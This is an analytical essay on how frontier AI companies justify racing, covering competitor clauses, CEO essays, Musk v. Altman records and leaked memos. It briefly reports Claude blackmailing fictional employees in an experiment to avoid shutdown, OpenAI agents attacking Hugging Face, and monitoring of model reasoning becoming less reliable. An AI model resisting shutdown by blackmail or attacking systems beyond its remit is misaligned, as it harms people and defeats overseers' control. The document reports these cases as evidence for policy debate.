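Competitor clauses have an advantage over private reasoning because anyone can read the principle before the company acts on it and later compare the company's conduct with the conditions it set. It is much harder to hold a leader to a justification invented after the decision. The clauses also pass Kant's publicity test, since companies announce them without defeating their purpose.

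California's SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so OpenAI would break the law if it used the clause without making the announcement it promised. Google DeepMind made no such promise, so it would have fewer commitments to violate. The law also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. But a company that invokes an exception already in its framework could say that it hasn't changed anything, so a vaguer clause leaves a developer with less to explain.

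The company that invokes a clause also judges whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, usually without having seen them. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, by contrast, the company was interpreting wording about its own model, which it could at least test.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a careless developer's release creates a 1 per cent chance of severe harm, and four others each find that relaxing their own safeguards would add only 0.2 percentage points. Each can call its contribution small, yet together they raise the chance to 1.8 per cent. The promise to stay more protective than the rival only requires a company to stay slightly above the lowest standard in the industry, so the least careful developer would set the level for everybody else.

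Anthropic's older clause came closest to the tradition's idea of a moral remainder. If the company had lowered its safeguards, it would have owed an admission of how dangerous AI had become and a serious effort to persuade the government to regulate it. These obligations were modest, and the company would have judged for itself whether it had met them. Still, it would have used its own lapse to argue for rules that would make further lapses unnecessary.

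A useful clause would require the company to name the rival, unless security prevented it, and to disclose its evidence, the safeguards it was dropping and the added risk. The company would also have to set a date for restoring the safeguards or defending its decision again. Someone outside the company would check the parts it couldn't publish. OpenAI's clause covers some of this but doesn't specify when the company would restore the safeguards.

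Even a perfect clause would not cover most racing, because it applies only when a company lowers a safeguard that its framework requires. A developer can respond to a rival by shortening its tests, training its next model sooner or putting more people on capabilities than on safety, all without invoking the clause. A small amendment to SB 53 could cover some of this. Companies already have to publish each model's release date, and the legislature could also require them to say whether a competitor's plans changed that date and what safety work they cut to meet it.

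## Do AI leaders' published essays justify racing?

Nothing in California's law makes a chief executive explain why the company is in a hurry, but several AI leaders have written about it anyway. Their essays are the closest thing the public has to a defence of racing by the people who decide to race. The demands of the dirty-hands tradition suggest six questions to ask about them:

1. Does the author admit a wrong, or at least a cost to other people?
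2. Does the author say how large the risk is?
3. Does the author name commercial and personal motives?
4. Does the author consider alternatives to racing?
5. Does the author say what would make the company stop?
6. Does the author submit the decision to anyone else's judgment?

The question about admitting a wrong comes from Walzer, and the rest come mostly from Thompson.

### The essays

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written the most. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, spends about 20,000 words on the dangers of AI, from models that turn on people to a permanent dictatorship. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposes a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. His September essay calls for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines a law and announces that Anthropic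 delayed a training run.

Sam Altman's essays are shorter and more cheerful. In February 2025 he wrote about spreading the benefits of AGI to "everyone on Earth", perhaps by giving each person a budget of computing power, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025). *The Gentle Singularity* followed that June. A year later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, opened *Built for broad benefit* (2026) with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. Three months later, Pachocki published a much darker essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026).

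| Question | Amodei, 2026 | Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | Pachocki, *An Alien Mind* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or cost | November: "being ahead also accelerates the field" | Whole classes of jobs will go | Doesn't claim that speeding up is "the right collective action" |
| Size of the risk | January: "our odds are good" | No figure | No figure, but "no one is prepared for the consequences" |
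| Motives | September: "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" | None discussed | To "remain at the frontier of AI research" |
| Alternatives | January: slowing is "fundamentally untenable". September: "We must slow the pace" | None discussed | "coordinating to slow down future development as needed" |
| What would stop the company | November: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" | Nothing specified | OpenAI will "withhold further scaling as needed" |
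| Others' judgment | June: release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed" | Society should set broad limits on use | "widely mandated safety bars" |

Two other leaders have said too little to fill a column in the table. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, joined Altman and Amodei in signing a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In January 2026 he said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in, a condition that any one of them could defeat by refusing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published a short letter in 2025 about "personal superintelligence". He gave safety a couple of sentences, and contrasted Meta with companies that would rather use superintelligence to automate all valuable work. The contrast suggests that others would handle superintelligence worse, but he never says that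 Meta is exposing anyone to serious danger, so he has no such danger to justify by necessity. The table is therefore a little unfair to Amodei and Pachocki, who have said much more that critics can examine.

### A cost, but not quite a wrong

Pachocki comes closest to describing dirty hands. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, because he thinks this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He stresses that he isn't saying the research community as a whole should greatly accelerate. He is describing a prisoner's dilemma as a participant, making a choice that he doesn't recommend to everyone. But he doesn't say that OpenAI wrongs anyone by making it.

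He also has an argument for speed that doesn't depend on who wins. He thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is that the world will need powerful and well-behaved AI to secure its computer systems and to stop rogue agents as they act. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and calls racing at all costs absurd. The argument has some force, since models can already break into many systems. But it is partly circular, because the same race will produce some of the agents that people will need protection from.

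Amodei openly discusses how AI could harm other people. In January he repeated his prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and worried that people of lower cognitive ability could become an underclass. He even ranked AI companies fourth among the actors he fears might use AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres.

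Amodei is less clear about whether any of this involves a wrong. In January he wrote that powerful AI probably became inevitable when humanity invented the transistor, or perhaps even when it learned to control fire. If that's true, nobody is responsible for its existence, and a founder can only be blamed for building it badly. But in November he accepted some of the responsibility, recalling the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". Zaibert's argument that leaders must defend their decision to enter a dirty situation applies here, and Amodei has a defence.

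### The race to the top

Amodei calls this defence the "race to the top". A company at the frontier develops safety techniques and publishes them, and other companies adopt them. Talented people prefer to work for responsible employers, so rivals copy responsible practices to hire them. The company also publishes detailed analyses of the risks, which help society oversee the industry. Amodei argues that if all this works, the world is safer than it would be without Anthropic.

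He says this does *not* mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. So he doesn't use the usual necessity argument to justify racing OpenAI or Google, since a company can set a good example without finishing first. He does use it to justify racing dictatorships, writing in the same essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That is a reason for some company in a democracy to lead, but not for that company to be Anthropic.

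Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and draws its competitors into both. He thinks this is a poor trade because even the industry's best safety practices are woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can lead a race to the top from second place. Amodei answers that a company in first place can pull the others along with more force.

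In a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Roger Dearnaley wrote that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of doom at around 15 to 25 per cent. Dearnaley then assumed, as rough figures, that things have an 80 per cent chance of going right if Anthropic builds the technology quickly and only a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. He concluded that, on those figures, stopping unilaterally is a bad bet.

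Suppose, though, that Anthropic has only a one in four chance of getting there first. If it stops, the chance of a good outcome is 60 per cent. If it carries on without affecting its rivals, the chance is a quarter of 80 plus three quarters of 60, or 65 per cent. That gain disappears if Anthropic's presence hurries its rivals enough to lower the chance of a good outcome when one of them wins from 60 to about 53 per cent. If its good example raises that chance to 65 per cent, the overall chance rises to almost 69. So the case for Anthropic's existence depends more on how it affects its competitors than on how careful it is.

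Amodei's evidence is mostly a story about hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The story is plausible, but Amodei is an interested party, and it is evidence mainly about practices that are cheap enough to copy. In January he described an expensive one. Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons account for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of answering users on some models. Only some other companies have similar filters, and Amodei feared that companies would start removing them to save money. He concluded that no company could solve this problem by voluntary action, so by his own account the race to the top is weakest for the most expensive safety practices.

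The phrase "our odds are good" is compatible with a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, because four in five are good odds in most bets, but few readers would guess that number from the phrase. In November, Amodei wrote that with the right choices "we can make [the risks] very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. That complaint is fairer to the opening of the November essay than to the January essay, which went through the evidence that models misbehave and explained why he thinks training and inspecting them can help. But even if these methods can reduce the risk, that doesn't show how much will remain.

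### From "untenable" to "we must"

In January Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology almost as fast, and if every democracy held back, dictatorships would keep going. He allowed only for a slight slowdown, in which democracies would deny China advanced chips and use some of the resulting lead to be careful, but eight months later he wanted everyone to slow down.

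Amodei gave two reasons for the change. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had also convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could, within six to twelve months, take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models were so weak then that studying their misbehaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

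He deserves credit for changing his mind in public and giving reasons. But both reasons are about how dangerous AI has become, while his objection in January was that nobody could make the others stop. More danger makes a slowdown more desirable, but no easier to arrange. Either the obstacles were smaller than he had said, or something else had changed. Dearnaley guesses that Chinese companies have been falling behind since American ones made it harder to train on their models' outputs. If so, his January objection relied heavily on the premise that rivals were close behind, which could weaken within a year.

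In November he still rejected a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race anyway, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

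Amodei can reply that a country that stops first gives up part of its lead before getting anything in return. Lifland's plan partly answers this objection by letting the companies restart, so the remaining disagreement is largely about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland thinks the risk won't become very small without many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. If Lifland is right, no American company can be careful enough by itself, and the talks with China become the most important part of the plan.

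### Promises to stop

Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that building AI safely was *possible*. This is a very weak promise. Anthropic's leaders could be sure that safe AI is possible in principle and still think their next model has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster, and the promise wouldn't require them to stop. The promise also depends entirely on what those leaders believe. Anthropic's safety framework used to contain a firmer commitment to stop, but the company loosened it in February 2026.

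OpenAI's 2018 charter set a more specific condition, saying that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Altman has since written *Our Principles*, and a TechRadar reviewer who compared it with his earlier statements thought something had definitely changed.

Pachocki promises to withhold further scaling "as needed" but doesn't say who decides what is needed. He also believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Readers can hold him to that judgment, though it would be much stronger if he had given a date. If OpenAI is still scaling at full speed in a year or so without a safety breakthrough, its own chief scientist will have said in advance that this is irresponsible.

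### Asking for a judge

Amodei and Pachocki both want outside oversight of AI development. In June Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the release of any model that failed. By November he wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well. Pachocki would let auditors, governments or international bodies enforce safety standards. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Amodei has also signed an open letter by staff of the leading companies that asks for tools to pace AI development, and Anthropic has endorsed it.

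A leader who asks for a law that would bind their own company does more than publish an opinion, but until that law exists, the company still decides whether its own conduct is justified. Amodei recommends a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic's own commitment, which he calls an experiment, is to wait 14 days.

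In June he also wrote that the public concern about AI that follows when leaders are open about its risks "constitutes democratic accountability working as it should". He confuses accountability with publicity, though worried citizens can at least press legislators to create the powers he has asked for.

### Six weeks

Readers can compare Amodei's words with some of his company's conduct, because on 30 November he announced a delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide, so it postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no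 incident prompted it.

Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day waiting period sounds less impressive but would cause longer delays. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would increase those delays to about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively, though Lifland warns that these estimates are very uncertain.

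"Very substantial" and "two to three days" could both be right, because a company whose next model comes out six weeks late may lose customers even if its research hardly slows. But the necessity argument is about who reaches dangerous capabilities first, and by that measure Anthropic gave up very little. Amodei evidently judged that Anthropic could wait six weeks without letting a worse developer get there first, and he hasn't shown that it couldn't wait twelve.

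Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Jacob Young replied that after such a public statement, a fake pause would probably lead someone at the company to blow the whistle. Dearnaley added that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work, which is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. The original training schedule would settle the question, and Anthropic's embedded evaluators may be able to see it.

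The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was unimpressed by all of this. In September he had compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. He calculates that even if disaster is six model generations away, waiting 14 days each time would delay it by only 84 days. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world has a duty to take every chance to delay doing so, whatever their competitors do.

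Häggström's principle is convincing if stopping would delay the disaster. By Dearnaley's figures, though, stopping might make the disaster more likely, because it would leave AI development to less careful companies. A leader who makes this argument would have to show that the company is safer than the others and that its presence doesn't speed them up too much, and Amodei admits that being ahead does speed them up. The wider debate is about a strategy called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), which Scott Alexander has argued against. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have answered him.

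### Marketing and self-interest

Many readers suspect that these essays are advertisements. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, called the January essay a must-read, more for its remedies than its warnings, but also saw marketing in it. Quartz described the same essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". The Decoder noted that the June essay came out around the time that Anthropic filed draft paperwork for a public share offering and released a new model. Altman's critics are harsher. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) said many of his statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than serious thought about the future. *Thanks For the Memos*, a commentary on *The Gentle Singularity*, thanks him for sharing his views but accuses him of trying to convince readers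 that everything will be fine.

Warnings can sell a product. An executive who says that AI will soon be as capable as a country full of geniuses is also telling investors what they might own. Other admissions are much harder to read as advertising, because a company gains little by telling its customers that it can't fully control what it sells them. Pachocki explains that OpenAI's main method for catching misbehaviour is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and that this method is becoming less reliable. Amodei reports that Claude, in an experiment, sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down.

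Candour can also harm AI leaders and their companies. The Texas and Florida suits both use past warnings from Altman and OpenAI against them. Amodei says that many people have urged him to stop criticising government policy, in case officials retaliate. But he also says that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year he ignored them, so his candour had not yet done much visible harm to the company's standing with investors.

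He does write about his motives. In September he described his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later, and his own early-stage cancer, which would have been untreatable fifty years ago. These are reasons to want AI quickly, and readers should know about them. He also says that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The pledge looks a little like a price for racing, but he presents it as something rich people owe in a very unequal economy. Donors can usually choose who gets their money, so the pledge also has the fault that Walzer found in Weber's hero, who sets his own price.

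In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks his sincerity doesn't matter much. Karpf argues that Amodei's worries clearly come second to his commercial ambitions, because he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also accuses him of favouring only regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring every company to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out.

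Amodei has a fairly good answer to the charge about regulation. He says the California and New York laws Anthropic supported exempt smaller companies, so they burden Anthropic and spare its challengers. That is slightly too strong, since some of California's lighter duties also cover smaller frontier developers. In November he also opposed weakening AI companies' liability for harm, and said that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules than Congress does. A company seeking a law that suited it would probably want the opposite on both. And any rule that requires good practice will burden careful companies less than careless ones, which is much of the reason to have it.

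Karpf's objection to the industry shaping its own rules is harder to answer, because even a sincere author decides which facts the public can debate. Amodei has acknowledged this about Anthropic's safety reports, some of which run to hundreds of pages. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes his admission in the September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

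## What do court records and leaks show about the private reasoning?

In a lawsuit, a company loses much of its choice about what to disclose, because its opponent can demand its emails and a judge can make them public. This happened to OpenAI in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, and gave it much of its early money. He left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He accused his former partners of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. His lawyers obtained years of emails, texts and private notes, and OpenAI published more in its own defence.

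Most of these documents are about money and control, but in some the founders explain why they wanted to build a technology they considered dangerous. Readers can compare those reasons with what OpenAI was telling the public at the time.

### The case for building it first

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would be paid as they would at a startup. The email appears in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong.

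This very short version of the necessity argument predates OpenAI. Altman doesn't explain why Google would be worse, or why his own group would be more careful. Musk gave his reason the following February, when he told Brockman that DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and was causing him "extreme mental stress".

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015. In the passage quoted by Fortune (2015), the founders said that once human-level AI was within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. Fortune took this as a worry about research at companies such as Google and Facebook. The passage leaves out the founders' belief that AI was unstoppable and their hope of beating Google to it. Brockman had told Musk in November that he wanted to enter the field "as a neutral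 group". "Neutral" was a stretch, given that on launch day Altman was planning pay rises to fend off DeepMind's counteroffers and Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned". The private reasons add a race against a rival to the public ones but don't quite contradict them, since someone can want all of humanity to benefit and think that a Google victory would prevent it.

In June 2015 Altman also proposed that five people govern the lab: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. He had been planning a public letter on AI regulation and now wanted to hold it until the lab was running. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Starting the lab first may well have made the letter more credible, but it also meant the founders would enter the race before asking the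 public to help set its rules.

### Openness, for the time being

When OpenAI launched, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work, according to Futurism's *Elon Musk Helps Launch OpenAI, Non-Profit Dedicated to Artificial Intelligence*. Three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, Sutskever told his co-founders that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI.

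Sutskever was responding to a warning sent to Musk that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous". The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) identifies the sender as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Sutskever agreed that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything could help an unscrupulous person with a lot of computing power. But he thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup."

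OpenAI soon made the safety half of this reasoning public. In March 2016 Brockman got Musk's approval to tell *Wired* that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. On an early version of its mission page, OpenAI said it would not keep information private "for private benefit", but expected to create formal processes for withholding technology when there were safety concerns. The private and public reasons match in this case. The page is also a small step towards Thompson's second-order publicity, because OpenAI announced its grounds for secrecy before it had much to withhold, though nobody outside OpenAI had approved them.

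OpenAI's founders saw its openness partly as a way to recruit researchers, but that reason stayed private. Researchers who took a pay cut because they admired the openness might have wanted to know it.

By March 2023 OpenAI's public reasons for withholding information had changed. Its GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety. OpenAI now acknowledged keeping information private partly for its own advantage, which it had once said it wouldn't do.

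### Who would control AGI

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders believed they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. In a July memo, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Nine days later, Musk shared a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He expected the Chinese to do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and called this "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed. He proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit in 2018, and later turn into a government project, at a date he wrote as "??".

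The talks about the for-profit broke down over control. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

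If Google's victory would be dangerous because one person might end up in charge, a rival controlled by one person doesn't remove the danger. This is a good objection to many necessity arguments.

Brockman and Sutskever also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had been driving their decisions, and that they had been ready to sweep questions about long-term control "under the rug". They told Altman, whom a board would dismiss six years later for a lack of candour, that they couldn't fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation". Musk had already declared the discussions over when Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

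The public heard nothing about this dispute at the time. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that would unduly concentrate power. Altman testified at the trial that OpenAI was founded partly because of worry about who would control AGI (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*, 2026). He also described a "hair-raising moment" when Musk, asked what would happen to the company after his death, said he might pass it on to his children (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

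The emails from 2017 support this testimony, so Altman didn't invent the worry for the jury. The private reasons also match the principle in the charter. But OpenAI now says it "came close to accepting" Musk's terms. That would have been important for readers of the charter to know in 2018, because the company's leaders had nearly given one man the kind of power they were promising to prevent.

### Brockman's notes

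Brockman kept private notes, which Musk calls a diary. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted them in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial. In September 2017, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Fortune, 2026). He later said under oath that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but that "it definitely mattered" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026)). On the witness stand in May, he valued his OpenAI stake at almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026)).

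When it launched, OpenAI said that it didn't need to generate a financial return. A founder's wish to get rich doesn't make that statement false, because the statement was about the organisation, but the wish is a motive that the public hadn't heard about. Motives are irrelevant to Kant's publicity test. They are harder to set aside when judging the necessity argument, because it depends on the claim that *these people* would handle AI better than their rivals, and their motives are evidence about whether that claim is true.

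The most disputed entry is from 6 November 2017. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public mission. He also wrote that they couldn't tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie."

Musk's lawyers treated this as a confession. OpenAI replies in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Brockman was deciding against making a false promise. Musk had asked for a formal commitment to the nonprofit and two more board seats for himself, and Brockman and Sutskever never agreed to it. The longer extract supports OpenAI's reading, because in the next lines Brockman works out that they could honestly say they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. A later passage is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's account. In it, Brockman predicts that Musk will "correctly"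 accuse them of dishonesty, because they still hoped to set up a for-profit without him.

The judge ruled that Greg Brockman's notes could be interpreted in different ways, one of which would support Musk's claim of fraud, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026). OpenAI was still presenting itself to the public as a nonprofit, which it was, but the notes contradict any impression that its leaders had decided to keep it one.

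### "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies"

Some of the private documents make the leaders look better. On 31 January 2018 Musk warned that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied with a plan to expand, but he also wrote that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". Ten weeks later OpenAI published its charter, in which it promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first. Brockman didn't write his email for publication, yet the reasons he gave closely match the public ones.

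In the same email, Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". This suggests that the promise was more likely to last while it helped OpenAI hire people and raise money. It doesn't show that Brockman was pretending, because people can sincerely hold a principle and also find it useful.

Brockman also told Musk that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. The necessity argument needs a premise like this, that the company making it is more careful than its rivals. Brockman's private estimate was much too optimistic, judging by what Pachocki wrote about the state of alignment more than eight years later.

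By 2020 the main theme in the records was the pressure to raise money. OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its model GPT-3 that September, and Musk complained publicly that this was the opposite of open. In October Altman texted him that OpenAI couldn't "hold a candle to DeepMind" unless it raised many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft seemed likely to ask for the fewest concessions in return. OpenAI had been saying publicly since 2019 that it needed billions for computing. In the text, Altman added that it needed the money to keep up with DeepMind. Musk advised him that being hypocritical, or at least appearing so, wasn't a winning approach.

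### What the jury decided

After three weeks of testimony, the jury considered claims that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). He had filed the case in 2024. The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

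The jury therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, or whether its leaders had been honest with Musk. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors also never reached the questions of whether Microsoft had helped with any breach and whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him. The verdict does imply that Musk could have discovered what he was complaining about earlier than he said. That is modest evidence that OpenAI's change of structure was visible, at least to a co-founder, but it doesn't show that anyone was candid in 2017.

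Even a ruling on the merits would not have settled whether the race was justified, because each side attacked the other's motives for racing and had little reason to question racing itself. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk's concern was winning the race with Google (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026)), while his side accused OpenAI's leaders of wanting money.

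Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and Musk's only expert witness on AI technology, came closest to questioning this reasoning. He told the jury that there was a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", but eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* points out that this didn't show OpenAI had broken any specific promise. He had gone further in a December 2025 deposition, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, saying that people would accept an extinction risk of about one in 100 million per year and that nothing company leaders say gives any reason to believe the risk is close to that.

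### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Russell also testified that Hassabis had told him DeepMind was "in a race that they couldn't pull out of". This account is second-hand, but it fits Hassabis's public support for a pause if everyone else joined, and suggests more pessimism about whether they ever would.

In February 2025, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff in a memo, which the *New York Times* reported, that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and that 60 hours a week was the sweet spot for productivity. He also complained that Google's products had too many filters. That same month, Hassabis and a colleague wrote on Google's public blog that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. Both statements describe a race, but only Brin's private memo connects it with longer hours and fewer filters.

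Meta's messages came out in a copyright suit brought by authors. In October 2023 Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, wrote to a colleague that Meta needed to learn how to build frontier models and "win this race". Meta argued publicly that giving away its Llama models would help other people improve and test them. The message adds a competitive motive, which is unsurprising for a company. Meta's leaders have never said that they must race to protect the world from somebody worse, so the message doesn't contradict a necessity argument.

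Most of the evidence about xAI in the trial exhibits comes from emails that Musk wrote years before he founded the company. When he left OpenAI's board in February 2018, OpenAI told the public that his departure would avoid a future conflict of interest with Tesla, his car company. The conflict was real, but the announcement left out the more important reason, which Musk had given the founders, that OpenAI was failing. In a text from that month, he wrote that Tesla would "actively try to move three or four people" over from OpenAI.

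Musk's conduct in 2023 is harder to reconcile. In March he signed an open letter asking every lab to pause training its most powerful systems for at least six months. OpenAI says he started xAI that same month. He announced the company in July. xAI had no model yet, so he could support the pause without breaking it, but readers of the letter would have wanted to know that one of its most famous signatories was about to compete with those labs.

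### Anthropic's pitch and Amodei's memo

In April 2023 TechCrunch published extracts from a document that Anthropic had shown to investors. In it, Anthropic predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." A month earlier, Anthropic had said publicly that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it generally didn't publish research that would.

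The prediction gives investors a strong reason to hurry, and it is hard to reconcile with Dario Amodei's later claim that a company can lead a "race to the top" without finishing first. If nobody can catch the leaders, a careful company in fourth place won't influence them for long. A company can sincerely want AI to advance slowly and still think it must be among the leaders, but of the Anthropic documents, this one comes closest to contradicting the company's public reasons.

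It was also a sales pitch, and Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate because investors pay more for a stake in a company that could win the race permanently. The prediction of a permanent winner looks doubtful so far, since Amodei himself says the leading American companies are still only months apart.

In July 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. His message, which *WIRED* obtained, is the clearest private statement of dirty hands by an AI leader. He admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators, called this a real downside and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But he argued that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult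 principle to run a business on.

Amodei's public position was that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. He saw the tension between this and taking Gulf investment, and tried to resolve it by saying Anthropic would accept only investments that gave the Gulf governments no power over the technology. Anthropic would still oppose building the largest data centres in the region, because those would give the governments that power. He conceded that even the hope of future investment could give them some influence. He also blamed the other companies for putting Anthropic at a disadvantage by being willing to build there.

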